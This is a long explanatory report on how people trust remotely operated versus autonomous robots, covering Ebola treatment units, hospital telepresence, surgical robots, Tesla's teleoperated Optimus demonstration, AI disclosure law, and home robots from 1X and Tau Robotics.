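The Ebola epidemic of 2014 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone killed at least 11,000 people. Feeding patients and cleaning up after them exposes staff to infected fluids, so they work in plastic suits. A suit takes about an hour each to put on and take off, and staff can do only 40 to 50 minutes of useful work in one because of the heat, according to *Robots without borders*, a podcast from Oregon State University's engineering college. A teleoperated robot could do some of that work without exposing anyone.

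Kraft and Smart (2016), in *Seeing is Comforting*, noted that nobody had tested how patients would react to such robots. In a simulated Ebola treatment unit, they tested three hypotheses about patients' comfort and their trust in the operator and the robot. Patients trusted the operator more when they could see that person. The abstract reports this gain only for the operator, so the experiment is not evidence that a visible operator makes people trust the robot.

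Oregon State University modelled its mock treatment unit on those of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation, with two full-size cots, a drip stand and overhead cameras. Volunteers pretend to be ill and lie on a cot while robots work around them, and researchers measure the volunteers' heart rate and sweating. Bill Smart, who leads the work, says that people tend to be more relaxed when they can see a person controlling the robot. He recommends a window in real treatment units so that patients can see the operator.

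A window lets patients confirm that there is an operator, see the operator's face, and check whether the operator is paying attention. An experiment could separate these effects by telling one group about the operator, showing a second group the operator's photograph, and giving a third a window. The results would matter for robots whose operators work in another city, because their patients can see the operator only on a screen, if at all.

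In the Robot House, visitors who had met Pepper's controller rated the robot less sincere. This does not contradict Kraft and Smart, because a patient can think better of the operator after seeing them and still find the robot less genuine because someone else is choosing its words.

Healthy volunteers in Oregon also have much less to fear than a patient with Ebola who has never seen a robot. According to the podcast, Médecins Sans Frontières has found that rumours of health workers killing people keep some villagers away from treatment, and Smart thinks that robots make this suspicion worse. If a relative goes into a tent with a robot and dies, the family may blame the robot. Smart suggests giving village children radio-controlled cars, then telling their parents that the clinic's robots work in much the same way. People would then learn about the operator before they fall ill.

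Smart's group also tested whether people follow instructions from medical staff who are not in the room. In the experiment, described in slides titled *Robotics to Improve Patient Care for Highly Infectious Diseases*, staff asked people to drink, either in person or by telepresence. There was no strong difference in how well people followed the instructions, but the group found flaws in the design and planned a new experiment comparing telepresence with staff in protective suits. That is a fairer comparison for Ebola, since a nurse behind goggles and a mask is also hard to recognise as a person.

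Patients may want to watch the robot as well as its operator. *Enhancing Patient Acceptance of Robotic Ultrasound through Conversational Virtual Agent* (2025) describes a robot that performs ultrasound scans while a computer-generated character talks to the patient. People trusted the system more with the character than without it, and most when they could see the robot beside the character. Trust was lower when the display hid the robot by replacing the whole scene with a virtual one. Several participants with robotics experience disliked being unable to see the arm, because they worried about malfunctions. The character was software, so the experiment does not show whether a human operator would reassure people more, but it suggests that a friendly voice does not make up for being unable to see the robot.

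### Doctors on a screen

Most remotely operated robots that patients have met show a doctor's face and transmit the doctor's voice, but do not touch anyone. *Robotic telepresence*, a survey in the *American Journal of Surgery*, asked 24 patients and 26 relatives in a surgical intensive care unit about such a robot. Ninety-two percent were comfortable with it, 84% found communication easy and 92% wanted the unit to keep using it. Ninety-two percent also did not believe that the doctor cared less about them because of the robot.

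With 50 respondents, 92% means 46 people, and the true figure could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. Everyone surveyed had dealt with the robot at least once, but patients who died or were too ill to fill in a form are unlikely to be among the 24. The full title calls the robot a "helpful adjunct", meaning an addition to care. A patient who sees a surgeon in person in the morning may be glad to see the same surgeon on a screen in the evening, but less glad to see the surgeon only on a screen.

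A robot may also add little to an ordinary video call. In a simulated check-up, 18 people aged 23 to 77 played patients for about 20 minutes. Nine saw the doctor on a tablet and nine on Temi, the wheeled robot with a screen that Choi and Kim used for their remote assistant. People with medical experience, including medical students, played the doctor from home. Trust averaged 4.33 out of 5 with the robot and 4.17 with the tablet, while satisfaction averaged 4.56 with the robot and 4.63 with the tablet. Neither difference was significant.

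With nine people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.4 standard deviations. Participants felt more as if they were meeting the doctor face to face with the robot (4.44 against 3.89), a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, but an experiment this small would miss a true gap of that size about two times in three. The trust questions were also mostly about the device, such as whether it would work without interruption, so they would not have picked up a change in trust in the doctor.

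In interviews, both groups mainly linked trust to their data. They worried that criminals might steal it, or said they did not know where it went. One participant said that a pensioner has little to lose if an illness becomes public, whereas an employer might hold it against a worker. Nobody seemed reluctant to talk about their health, and only one of the 18 closed the door.

### The prognosis in Fremont

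In early March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, 78, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, because he could not breathe. *California man learns he's dying from doctor on robot video* (2019), an Associated Press report carried by Inquirer, says that his family knew he was dying of chronic lung disease and that on Sunday 3 March he learned how little time he had left. CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* says he learned this on the Monday.

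MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) recounts how a telepresence robot came into a patient's room just after his daughter Catherine had left his bedside. His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was still there and filmed the visit. She did not recognise the doctor on the screen, and a nurse in the room stayed silent.

The doctor said a scan showed there was no lung left to work with, and that he could recommend only comfort care. Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear and the robot could not get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to him. When she asked whether the next step was hospice at home, the doctor answered, "I don't know if he's going to get home," according to CBS News. Quintana died on Tuesday 5 March.

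Catherine Quintana told reporters that such news "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Michelle Gaskill-Hames, a senior vice president at Kaiser Permanente, called the situation highly unusual and said that officials "regret falling short" of the patient's expectations. She also said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, that the video visit followed earlier visits by doctors and did not replace those conversations, and that hospital policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during remote consultations. Live Action, an anti-abortion group that covered the case, quotes the hospital as also saying that the word "robot" was "inaccurate and inappropriate", because the technology carried a live conversation.

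The hospital was right that a person had delivered the news, since a doctor chose every word, but the Quintanas experienced a machine and felt that nobody had come. Tanaka and colleagues' students had the opposite experience, sensing a person in a robot that was running by itself. The nurse's presence met the hospital's policy but did not change how the family felt, because the nurse took no part in the conversation.

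This single case, known mostly from what the family told reporters, does not show that patients generally dislike telepresence robots. Remote visits that go well do not make the news, and the intensive care survey suggests that patients generally like the robots. But the survey questions were about the robot in general, and people who are happy to discuss a dressing or a fever through a screen may still object to being told through one that they are dying.

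### Why a task is easier to accept than a conversation

When a doctor tells someone that they are dying, the visit is part of what the patient receives, whereas a glass of water is the same whether a nurse brings it or a distant operator delivers it by robot. Coming to the bedside takes time and effort, so a family may reasonably take it as a sign that the hospital thinks the patient matters. If the doctor appears on a robot's screen instead, the family may conclude, fairly or not, that nobody thought the news was worth delivering in person.

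Difficult conversations also need constant adjustment. A doctor in the room would probably have noticed that Quintana could not hear and walked round the bed. They could have sat down, taken his hand or waited with the family afterwards. A more mobile robot with a better speaker would solve the hearing problem, but it would not let a remote doctor do these other things.

The reason for the distance also matters. In an Ebola unit, distance protects the nurse from infection, and Smart hopes it will give patients more care. Patients there can see what they gain. The family in Fremont could see no such reason, even if a remote doctor was the quickest way to have the scan explained that evening.

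People also object much less to robots in hospitals when a human keeps the role. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* asked people whether European policymakers should promote robots in various roles. They were most opposed to robots performing as doctors or psychotherapists, and most favourable to robots assisting nurses or receptionists. Robots assisting a doctor were far more acceptable than robots acting as one. The average gap between each person's two answers was about 1.5 times the standard deviation of those gaps. The question was about policy and independent robots, so the answers do not show how people would feel about a doctor speaking through a robot.

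GARMI is a humanoid robot for elderly care that can work by itself or under a doctor's remote control. In a survey in autumn 2021, 166 visitors to a museum in Munich and a robotics centre in Garmisch-Partenkirchen rated how willing they would be to let it help them with particular tasks, from 1 ("I would never do it") to 5 ("I would immediately do it").

| Task | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Measure heart rate at the wrist | 4.50 |
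| Listen to the chest, doctor in control | 4.43 |
| Listen to the chest, robot on its own | 4.34 |
| Bring daily medicines that the person can recognise | 4.31 |
| Touch the forearm | 4.26 |
| Exercise the arm, with or without remote control | about 4.2 |
| Bring daily medicines that the person cannot recognise | 2.81 |
| Shave the face | 2.43 |

Remote control made almost no difference to the ratings, and the task mattered far more. Ratings were slightly higher when a doctor controlled the robot to listen to the chest, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.053). Ratings for arm exercises were practically identical. One possible explanation for the small effect of remote control is that all participants had first heard that a doctor could steer GARMI and had watched videos of one doing so. They may have assumed that a human was available even when the robot acted alone. They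 were also rating tasks they had not tried, which makes it easier to give high ratings.

The researchers interpreted the answers about medicines as a wish for a human in the loop, their term for keeping a person involved in the robot's work. But in this example the patient checks the pills, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people want a remote pharmacist to check them instead. Bhattacharjee and others found a similar preference among people with motor impairments who need help with eating. These people did not necessarily want a fully autonomous feeding robot, and preferred to control parts of the process themselves. Patients may sometimes care more about being able to check or stop the robot than about whether it has a human operator.

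The visitors to Garmisch-Partenkirchen also watched a live demonstration of remote arm exercises. They were much less afraid of GARMI than those in Munich, who saw only pictures and videos (3.23 against 2.07, where higher means less anxiety). This fits Smart's idea of showing villagers how a robot works, though people who sign up to visit a robotics centre may have been less afraid to begin with.

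### Who holds the surgical instruments

In ordinary robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same operating theatre, and steers the instruments. Systems such as the da Vinci move only when the surgeon does. In telesurgery, the surgeon operates the same kind of console from another building or city. In fully autonomous surgery, which is not yet on the market, the robot would do the operation itself.

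In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,221 American adults about three kinds of surgical robot. The first moves only under the surgeon's control, the second also offers guidance based on the patient's data, and the third operates by itself. People were more favourable to the first two than to the third. The surgeon controls every movement of the first two, so people's preferences followed whether a human was in control.

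The preference for a surgeon in control is better supported than the reasons for it. Shen and colleagues attribute people's attitudes to concerns about safety, reliability and lost time, but their measurements of the first two are weak. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently people answer several questions about the same thing, was 0.22 for personal safety and 0.26 for reliability, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The questions about time scored 0.75, but the article is inconsistent about the result, because lost time has the largest weight in the model while the abstract reports that people were less concerned about it. The answers also date from October 2020, before the public had any experience of today's AI.

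Many people do not know that a surgeon controls the robot during robotic surgery. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Boys and others in which 21% of 747 respondents thought current robots acted autonomously. *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt*, a national survey published in November 2025, found that 13% of 539 patients believed the robot performs the operation while a surgeon stands by. Seventy percent had never heard of robotic surgery.

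Of the Egyptian patients, 108 would choose robotic surgery for themselves, 288 would refuse it and 143 were unsure. Among those who had heard of it, 34% would choose it, compared with 14% of those who had not. Information may make people more willing, but people already interested in robots are also more likely to have read about them. Better evidence comes from another survey, in which participants became more comfortable after reading factual information about robotic surgery.

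A 2026 survey in the United Arab Emirates, *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, found similar confusion among mostly well-educated residents. Most had heard of robotic surgery, but few understood how much the surgeon controls. About a third preferred it to conventional surgery, and about a third thought it safe. Respondents feared malfunctions, technical unreliability and less human involvement. The last fear makes more sense if they were imagining an autonomous robot, since a surgeon steers the machine throughout. Some opposition to teleoperated surgery probably comes from mistaking it for autonomous surgery.

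Most patients who trust their surgeon seem not to mind whether a robot is involved. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, published in November 2026, asked 116 patients of a spine clinic to choose between identical operations by surgeons they trusted, one with a robot and one without. Seventy-three percent had no preference, 16% chose the robot and 11% chose surgery without it, although 69% believed that a robot could perform most or all of the operation. These patients already had a surgeon, and 101 of them were there for a first consultation, so their answers describe people who had decided to seek help.

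Distance adds a risk to robotic surgery. If the robot fails in an ordinary operation, the surgeon can leave the console and finish by hand, but a surgeon in another city depends on the network and the staff beside the patient. *Research*, an article in the health technology publication ICT&health, reports that telesurgery is as reliable as on-site robotic surgery and describes two remote operations at a Belgian hospital, one of them a hysterectomy. It adds that people are willing to join clinical studies but remain reluctant to undergo fully autonomous surgery.

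Shen and colleagues did not vary where the surgeon was, so their results cannot show how much of the public's goodwill would remain if the surgeon operated from another city. A study that began in October 2026 should help answer this. According to its registration, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Public Awareness, Trust, and Risk Perception Toward Robotic Surgery, Telesurgery and Telemedicine*, the researchers plan to recruit 1,000 people by the end of 2027, show them different video portrayals of the surgeon and the robot, and test whether they understand who controls the instruments. According to Syfrah, another site that lists the study, the researchers will also measure willingness to undergo remote surgery and fears of network failure, malfunction and unclear responsibility.

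### What is known about staff

Nurses and doctors also encounter these robots, and patients watch how the staff behave around them. In the Japanese bakeries, customers took to the robot more readily where the clerks worked with it. A nurse who introduces the doctor on the screen and repeats what a patient has missed might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this in a hospital.

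Very little research has examined whether medical staff trust robots. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2025 in which medical staff dealt with an actual robot and reported their trust in it, and found three such studies.

In the first, by Gombolay and others, 17 doctors and nurses received advice on decisions from Nao, the small humanoid, or from a computer. They trusted both about equally and trusted either more when its advice was good, though they liked the robot better. In the second, by Leoste and others, a Temi robot spent two weeks in an Estonian nursing clinic. Müller and colleagues report an increase in trust, since 55% of staff called the robot trustworthy beforehand and 60% did afterwards. But those figures are 11 of the 20 people who answered the first questionnaire and three of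 the five who answered the second. The 15 who did not answer again may have been the least interested in the robot.

The third study, by Vallée and others, involved 30 staff and a robot called Miroki. Staff trusted it more when the researchers introduced it as a character rather than as a machine, and more again when its face was expressive. A hidden person controlled Miroki, so these staff were judging a teleoperated robot. None of the three studies compared a remotely controlled robot with an autonomous one, or asked staff whether they trusted an operator.

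## Tesla's Optimus event and the disclosure of human control

At a Tesla party in October 2024, some guests chatted with humanoid robots that served them drinks, and found out afterwards that Tesla employees had done much of the talking. Like Ernest Quintana's family, they had experienced a remote person as a machine, but they enjoyed it.

Tesla unveiled a driverless taxi on 10 October at a party called "We, Robot" at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. About 20 prototypes of its humanoid robot, Optimus, walked among investors, analysts and fans. They poured drinks, posed for selfies and played rock, paper, scissors. It was the first time people outside the company could interact directly with them, according to *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd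 that Optimus would babysit, walk the dog and serve drinks, and could eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000.

### What software did and what people did

Tesla did not publish a full account of who or what controlled each function. The table combines statements from a Tesla engineer, Bloomberg's anonymous sources and outside observers.

| What guests saw | Who or what controlled it |
|---|---|
| Walking and balancing | Software |
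| Dancing | Software, possibly playing back a fixed routine |
| Conversation | Operators |
| Pouring drinks, gestures and hand games | Operators, to an extent that Tesla did not specify |
| Choosing where to walk and whom to approach | Unknown |

The engineer, Milan Kovac, wrote that the robots walked, balanced and danced on their own for about four hours. Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* quotes him as reporting only one fall, when someone's handbag caught a robot's hand. Bloomberg's sources also said that AI handled the walking, and that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions with guests. The roboticist Christian Hubicki judged from the robots' movements that people were controlling their upper bodies. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a post on The NESS blog based on an interview with him, explains that software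 has to handle balance because an operator does not receive the robot's position quickly enough to correct it.

This was simultaneous shared control, with software keeping the robot upright while an operator moved its arms and spoke. Kovac described the robots as "human assisted to some extent". That is fair for the machine as a whole, but operators handled the conversation and drink-serving that guests had come for.

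One of Bloomberg's sources said that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to get the software ready. This may explain why Tesla used operators, but it would probably have needed them even with more time. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that nearly two years later, the robots working in Tesla's own factories still ran on programming for specific tasks, in supervised areas. Using operators also made sense for safety, since a heavy robot that falls or misjudges a movement can injure someone. The post on The NESS described fully autonomous humanoids as too unreliable to mix with a crowd.

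### What guests heard when they asked

Musk did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks, so guests who wanted to know had to ask a robot, and the answers varied. The voice of a robot tending the bar told one guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." Mezha (2024), a Ukrainian technology site, reports that others heard "a little" when they asked how much AI was involved.

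The technology commentator Robert Scoble learned less when he asked a robot how much of it was AI. A male voice said that it could not disclose that. Scoble laughed and asked whether it was some or none, and the voice said that it "might be some". The Drive's *A Tesla Optimus AI ‘Robot’ Refused to Confirm If It’s Actually Running* describes the robot fidgeting with its fingers before answering. Scoble then asked a Tesla engineer, who told him that AI ran the robot when it walked.

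According to the post on The NESS, no operator lied when a guest asked directly. Tesla's operators therefore behaved better than the bakery operators in Osaka and Kyoto, who had been told to deny being human. But the inconsistent answers suggest that Tesla had not given its operators a common reply, or had told them to say as little as possible. Whether guests learned the truth depended on whether they thought to ask and which robot they asked.

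Tesla explained the human control later, in stages. Bloomberg's report appeared the week after the party, without a comment from Tesla. Kovac posted his message on Wednesday 16 October, six days after the party. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* describes a video Tesla released the next day, which showed Optimus walking around a Tesla facility, with captions stating that it could explore unfamiliar spaces autonomously.

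### The cues that gave the operators away

People who suspected a remote operator mostly noticed the conversation. Each robot had a different voice, and none sounded synthetic. The robots answered immediately in a noisy crowd and made matching gestures. The Drive's writer pointed to the word "gonna", which she could not imagine Siri or Alexa using. heise online's *We, Robots* adds that the robots made slips of the tongue and moved confidently in a dark room. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee argued that the show was either the best robotics demonstration ever or mostly the work of remote operators.

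These cues are roughly the reverse of those that Li and colleagues' viewers associated with AI. Observers of Optimus had more evidence than those viewers, since a conversation reveals more than a short clip. They also had a good idea of what software could do in 2024. Hubicki and other roboticists recognised teleoperation immediately, but they see far more robots than most guests do.

The party is a poor test of how well the cues work, because operators were behind all the conversations and nobody could wrongly suspect one. People who post that they spotted the human control also outnumber those who post that they missed it.

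Some of these cues have also become less reliable. In 2024 an instant answer suggested a person, but a year later Hriscu and colleagues had to slow down their language model to make it pass for an operator who was typing. Slips of the tongue and evasive answers may remain useful clues for longer, since designers could build them into a product but have little reason to.

### Guests, viewers and investors

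Most of the guests in press reports liked the robots, and some still did after learning about the operators. Scoble called it impressive that Tesla had brought so many robots into a crowd. Visitors did not seem very disappointed, according to Mezha. Xataka On describes guests who were surprised at first but grew sceptical as they questioned the robots. None of these accounts is a survey, and Tesla had invited the guests, many of whom were fans or shareholders.

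People who only saw the videos were more divided. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous* quotes one viewer who thought the technology was years ahead of any competitor's, but accuses Musk of tricking people. Viewers at home had less chance than guests at the bar of finding out about the human control, because they could not ask the robots questions.

The use of operators changed what investors could learn about Tesla from the event. Nancy Tengler, an investment manager who attended, wrote that Optimus "stole the show". Gene Munster, of the investment firm Deepwater, said it had "fooled" him, but he still thought it showed the potential of such products. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley concluded that the event had mainly demonstrated the robot's agility, and Toni Sacconaghi of Bernstein, a long-standing critic of Tesla, warned that estimates of its costs might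 be too low. Tesla's shares had their worst day in more than two months the day after the event. The fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the robots, because they were also disappointed by how little Musk said about the taxi, and Tesla had not yet acknowledged the operators.

These reactions concern trust in the company presenting the robot, which the laboratory questionnaires leave out. The critics objected that Tesla had let people believe in software it did not have, not that the operators were clumsy or the robots unsafe. None of the guests quoted objected that a stranger had been listening, perhaps because people at a company party expect its staff to overhear them.

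### Miami, and Optimus in late 2026

The episode made the public more likely to suspect that operators were controlling the robots in later demonstrations. In December 2025, Tesla showed Optimus at an event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video in which a robot handing out water knocks some bottles off a desk, raises both hands towards its head and falls backwards. Some viewers thought the robot had copied an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset.

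The guess is reasonable, because Tesla had trained its robots with workers in such headsets and had used operators at "We, Robot". But nobody outside Tesla knows what happened, and the company did not immediately answer Fortune's questions. Another possible explanation is that software trained on recordings of people reproduced a human gesture at the wrong moment, with nobody in control.

Two months earlier, Musk had described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and had said that nobody was controlling the robot when it did kung fu at a film premiere. Even if both statements are true, they do not show how much the robot decided for itself, since a robot repeating a rehearsed routine needs no operator either. Musk has drawn this distinction about others' robots, saying on an earnings call in mid-2026 that the impressive robot demonstrations online were "pre-programmed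 or remote controlled", according to AllMind's transcript.

By August 2026, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, mostly for its own testing, training and data collection. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla has improved their hands, durability and AI. In October he promised a video, within a month or two, of tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in an "Optimus Academy" because it lacks training data.

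Optimus's public appearances are still performances. On 5 and 6 December 2026, visitors to an ice-rink event at Battersea Power Station in London could watch the robot wave and pick up objects on a table. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) calls the demonstration staged and does not report who or what was controlling the robot.

### What disclosure people are owed

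Tesla could hardly expect ordinary guests to know that people were assisting the robots, since the robots fooled Munster, who analyses technology companies for a living. Tesla therefore had something to disclose, although Kovac wrote that "of course" people had assisted the robots, as though everyone knew.

Before saying anything private, guests need to know that a person can see and hear them. A sign at the bar reading "Our staff are talking to you through these robots" would have told them. Investors and future buyers need to know which functions the software can perform, which Tesla could have made clear by stating that AI handled only the walking. Kovac's message came too late to help guests, and it was too vague to tell investors what the software could do.

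The post on The NESS accepts that Disney need not explain its illusions, but does not excuse a robotics company demonstrating its own product. This distinction answers a defense that could be made of the show, that a party is entertainment and needs no more explanation than a theme park. Several guests enjoyed the robots after learning about the operators, which also weakens the objection to disclosure that Baba and colleagues drew from their festival trial.

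The law mostly addresses the opposite mistake, in which people take a machine for a human. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers AI systems meant to deal directly with people. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some law enforcement uses are exempt.

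Under the Act's timetable, this duty to inform people took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the separate requirements for high-risk systems but not this duty, so it should now apply to a talking robot that runs on AI.

Article 50 has no matching duty to disclose that a person is controlling a seemingly autonomous robot. A fully teleoperated robot with no AI falls outside the article. If Tesla repeated the party in Paris with the same mix of AI and human control, the software that walks the robots through the crowd might count as an AI system dealing with people. Telling guests only that they were dealing with an AI could then satisfy the article while misleading them into thinking that the AI was also doing the talking. The article's deepfake rule would not cover videos of a teleoperated robot, because they are genuine recordings, not material that AI has generated or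 altered.

California, where Tesla's event took place, has a law against undisclosed bots, but it covers only software that passes for a person online. More general laws could apply to a hidden operator. Consumer and securities laws forbid companies to mislead buyers and investors about what a product can do. European data protection law requires an organisation that records identifiable people to tell them who it is and why it is collecting the data. None of these laws specifically requires a company to disclose that a person is speaking through the robot.

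### How makers label their videos

Robot makers began labelling their videos under pressure from viewers. In January 2024, Tesla released a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a human hand at the edge of the frame making the movements the robot copied. Competitors then began adding "no teleoperation" to their videos, according to Gizmodo. Tesla's follow-up to "We, Robot" also carried labels. The post on The NESS argues that every video should state whether the robot is autonomous or teleoperated and whether the footage plays at normal speed.

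Labelling robot videos as autonomous or teleoperated is not yet standard practice. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One, from AGIBOT, had partial labels. Five, from Boston Dynamics, Unitree and UBTECH, did not say whether the robot was autonomous, and the site could not check the tenth, from 1X. Token Runner is a small site, and ten videos, three of them from Boston Dynamics, are too few to estimate a rate for the industry. The check does show that several leading makers still publish prominent videos without a label.

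Unitree marked one post in September "Fully Autonomous" but did not put that label on the October launch of its H2-X humanoid, which drew 14.7 million impressions on X. The launch video shows the robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped victim, but not whether an operator was steering, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Viewers who know that Unitree advertises autonomy when it can may reasonably suspect an operator when the label is missing. Most viewers see only one clip and cannot make that comparison, so omitting the label does the company little harm.

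A truthful "autonomous" label can still mislead, because a maker can film twenty attempts and publish only the one that worked. A success rate is a better measure. Figure reports that its newest model succeeded in 56% of attempts in 30 homes it had never encountered, counting an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A viewer who saw only clips of the successes would not know that the robot failed almost half the time.

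Captions on a video also don't inform people who meet the robot in person. At a live event, the operators could work in full view, as the post on The NESS recommends and as Smart proposes for Ebola wards. In a private home, the operator is usually somewhere else, so the robot itself has to show when a person is controlling it. 1X uses indicator lights on its household robot for this purpose.

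## Remote operators in private homes: 1X and Tau Robotics

A light on a robot can show people at home that somebody is operating it, but not who the operator is, how much they can see or what happens to the recording. Two companies have had to decide these things for paying customers. 1X, which began in Norway, sells a humanoid called NEO that stays in its owner's home. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends out humanoids to clean by the hour, each controlled by a remote operator.

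### A booked session with NEO

1X opened orders in October 2025. Buyers could pay $20,000 for one of the first robots or subscribe for $499 a month, after a refundable deposit of $200. On its product page, 1X's *NEO*, the company promises early owners "basic autonomy" and the help of an employee with anything more complex. An owner who wants such help goes through these steps:

1. The owner books a time for the chore in 1X's app.
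2. The owner approves the session. 1X says that its operators cannot take control without this approval.
3. At the agreed time, a 1X employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks through NEO's cameras and moves its body. NEO's indicator lights show that a person is in control.
4. The employee works within limits that the owner has set. NEO stays out of "no-go" zones, and software can blur the people it films.
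5. 1X uses the recording to train NEO's software, so that the robot may later do the same chore without an operator.

1X writes that its employee will "remotely supervise" NEO, but owners can expect that person to operate the robot as well as watch it. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, it did nothing autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). The Jerusalem Post's account of the same test differs slightly, saying that an operator handled most of the tasks, including the dishwasher and folding clothes.

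The limits in the fourth step also protect less than they seem to. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of a bedroom, but the robot's camera can still see in through an open door. Blurring hides a face but not the name on a pill bottle, and the software will probably miss some people because it has to find everyone in every frame.

### What NEO can do alone

1X said that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. Fortune reports that owners would need an operator for cleaning a bathroom or vacuuming. The software therefore does short chores in fairly public settings, while the operator does the long ones, in the rooms where people least want to be seen. An owner who uses NEO autonomously for almost the whole day may still have a stranger operating it in the bathroom.

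The reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had also doubted the Optimus show, objected that 1X is taking customers' money for NEO when the robot can't yet do all that the company promises. He also worried about mistakes with medicines and glass. Household robots in general are similarly limited. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that companies have deployed autonomous robots commercially for navigation, for example in food delivery, but not for most household tasks.

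Nobody seems to have reported a NEO at work in a paying customer's home by early December 2026. By May, 1X had started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026), published in mid-October, lists the robot among the year's best inventions. Ten days later, the Russian magazine Computerra described NEO as on sale but still dependent on an operator in a headset.

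All the public reactions to NEO so far come from reviewers, journalists and people watching videos. How owners feel after ten remote sessions is unknown, and may differ a lot from how they felt when they paid the deposit.

### Tau's cleaners and their prices

Tau launched its service in late July 2026 for customers it had selected from its applicants, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Its prices have since changed.

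| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| Late July 2026 | $30 for an hour with one robot |
| Early September 2026 | $30 for one robot, $60 for two |
| Early November 2026 | $60 for each weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit |

At the November price, a household could pay for weekly cleanings for more than six years before spending the $20,000 that NEO costs. The fees are far below Tau's costs, though. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings by November, which would have brought in $6,000 to $12,000 at $30 to $60 each.

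Tau's staff bring the robot to the door. An adult must be home for the whole visit, and Tau does not accept keys or door codes, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The robot vacuums, wipes counters, takes out the rubbish and scrubs toilets, but does not climb ladders or move heavy furniture. Tau gives its robots first names and specialities. Chelsea does kitchens and bathrooms, Tony does deep cleaning, and Elon makes weekly rounds of two neighbourhoods.

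### Two visits to a reporter's home

A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a clean at the $30 price without at first mentioning the magazine. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises what happened. The robot, about four and a half feet tall with 3D-printed claws for hands, struggled on the building's front stairs, then stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up.

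Cornelia Weinzierl, a co-founder of Tau, blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau did not charge for the visit and offered another. The second went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow, and called the experience "a taste of the future" in the article's headline.

The customer saw the robot freeze, but the cause of the stalls was in a room somewhere else. A customer would naturally trust the robot less after that, even though it may have been working perfectly. If an autonomous robot stalled, the customer would be right to blame the machine. The customer also could not have asked the operator what was wrong, because Tau switches off the robot's microphones. "Your operator can talk, and cannot hear you," the company explains on its website, as quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning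 service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026).

Other customers seem forgiving too. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) quotes Tammie Siew, who let a robot clean her apartment and found its stumbling almost endearing, "a little bit like watching a child". She did not want to clean the toilet herself and was happy to read a book while the robot worked slowly. By early September, Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes and had a waiting list.

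Siew's quoted remarks are about the robot, not the person operating it. She forgave its mistakes as she would a beginner's, though they were partly those of a trained adult steering an awkward machine. Tau's customers can show only that some people accept a remote operator, because people who object to being watched by a stranger don't join the waiting list.

### How much the operator does

Tau tells customers in its terms, "A person is controlling it." Accounts vary on how much that person controls the robot. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told KTVU that a human operator and AI control each robot together. He told CBS News that the robot did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly directed these actions. In November, Weinzierl said that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help.

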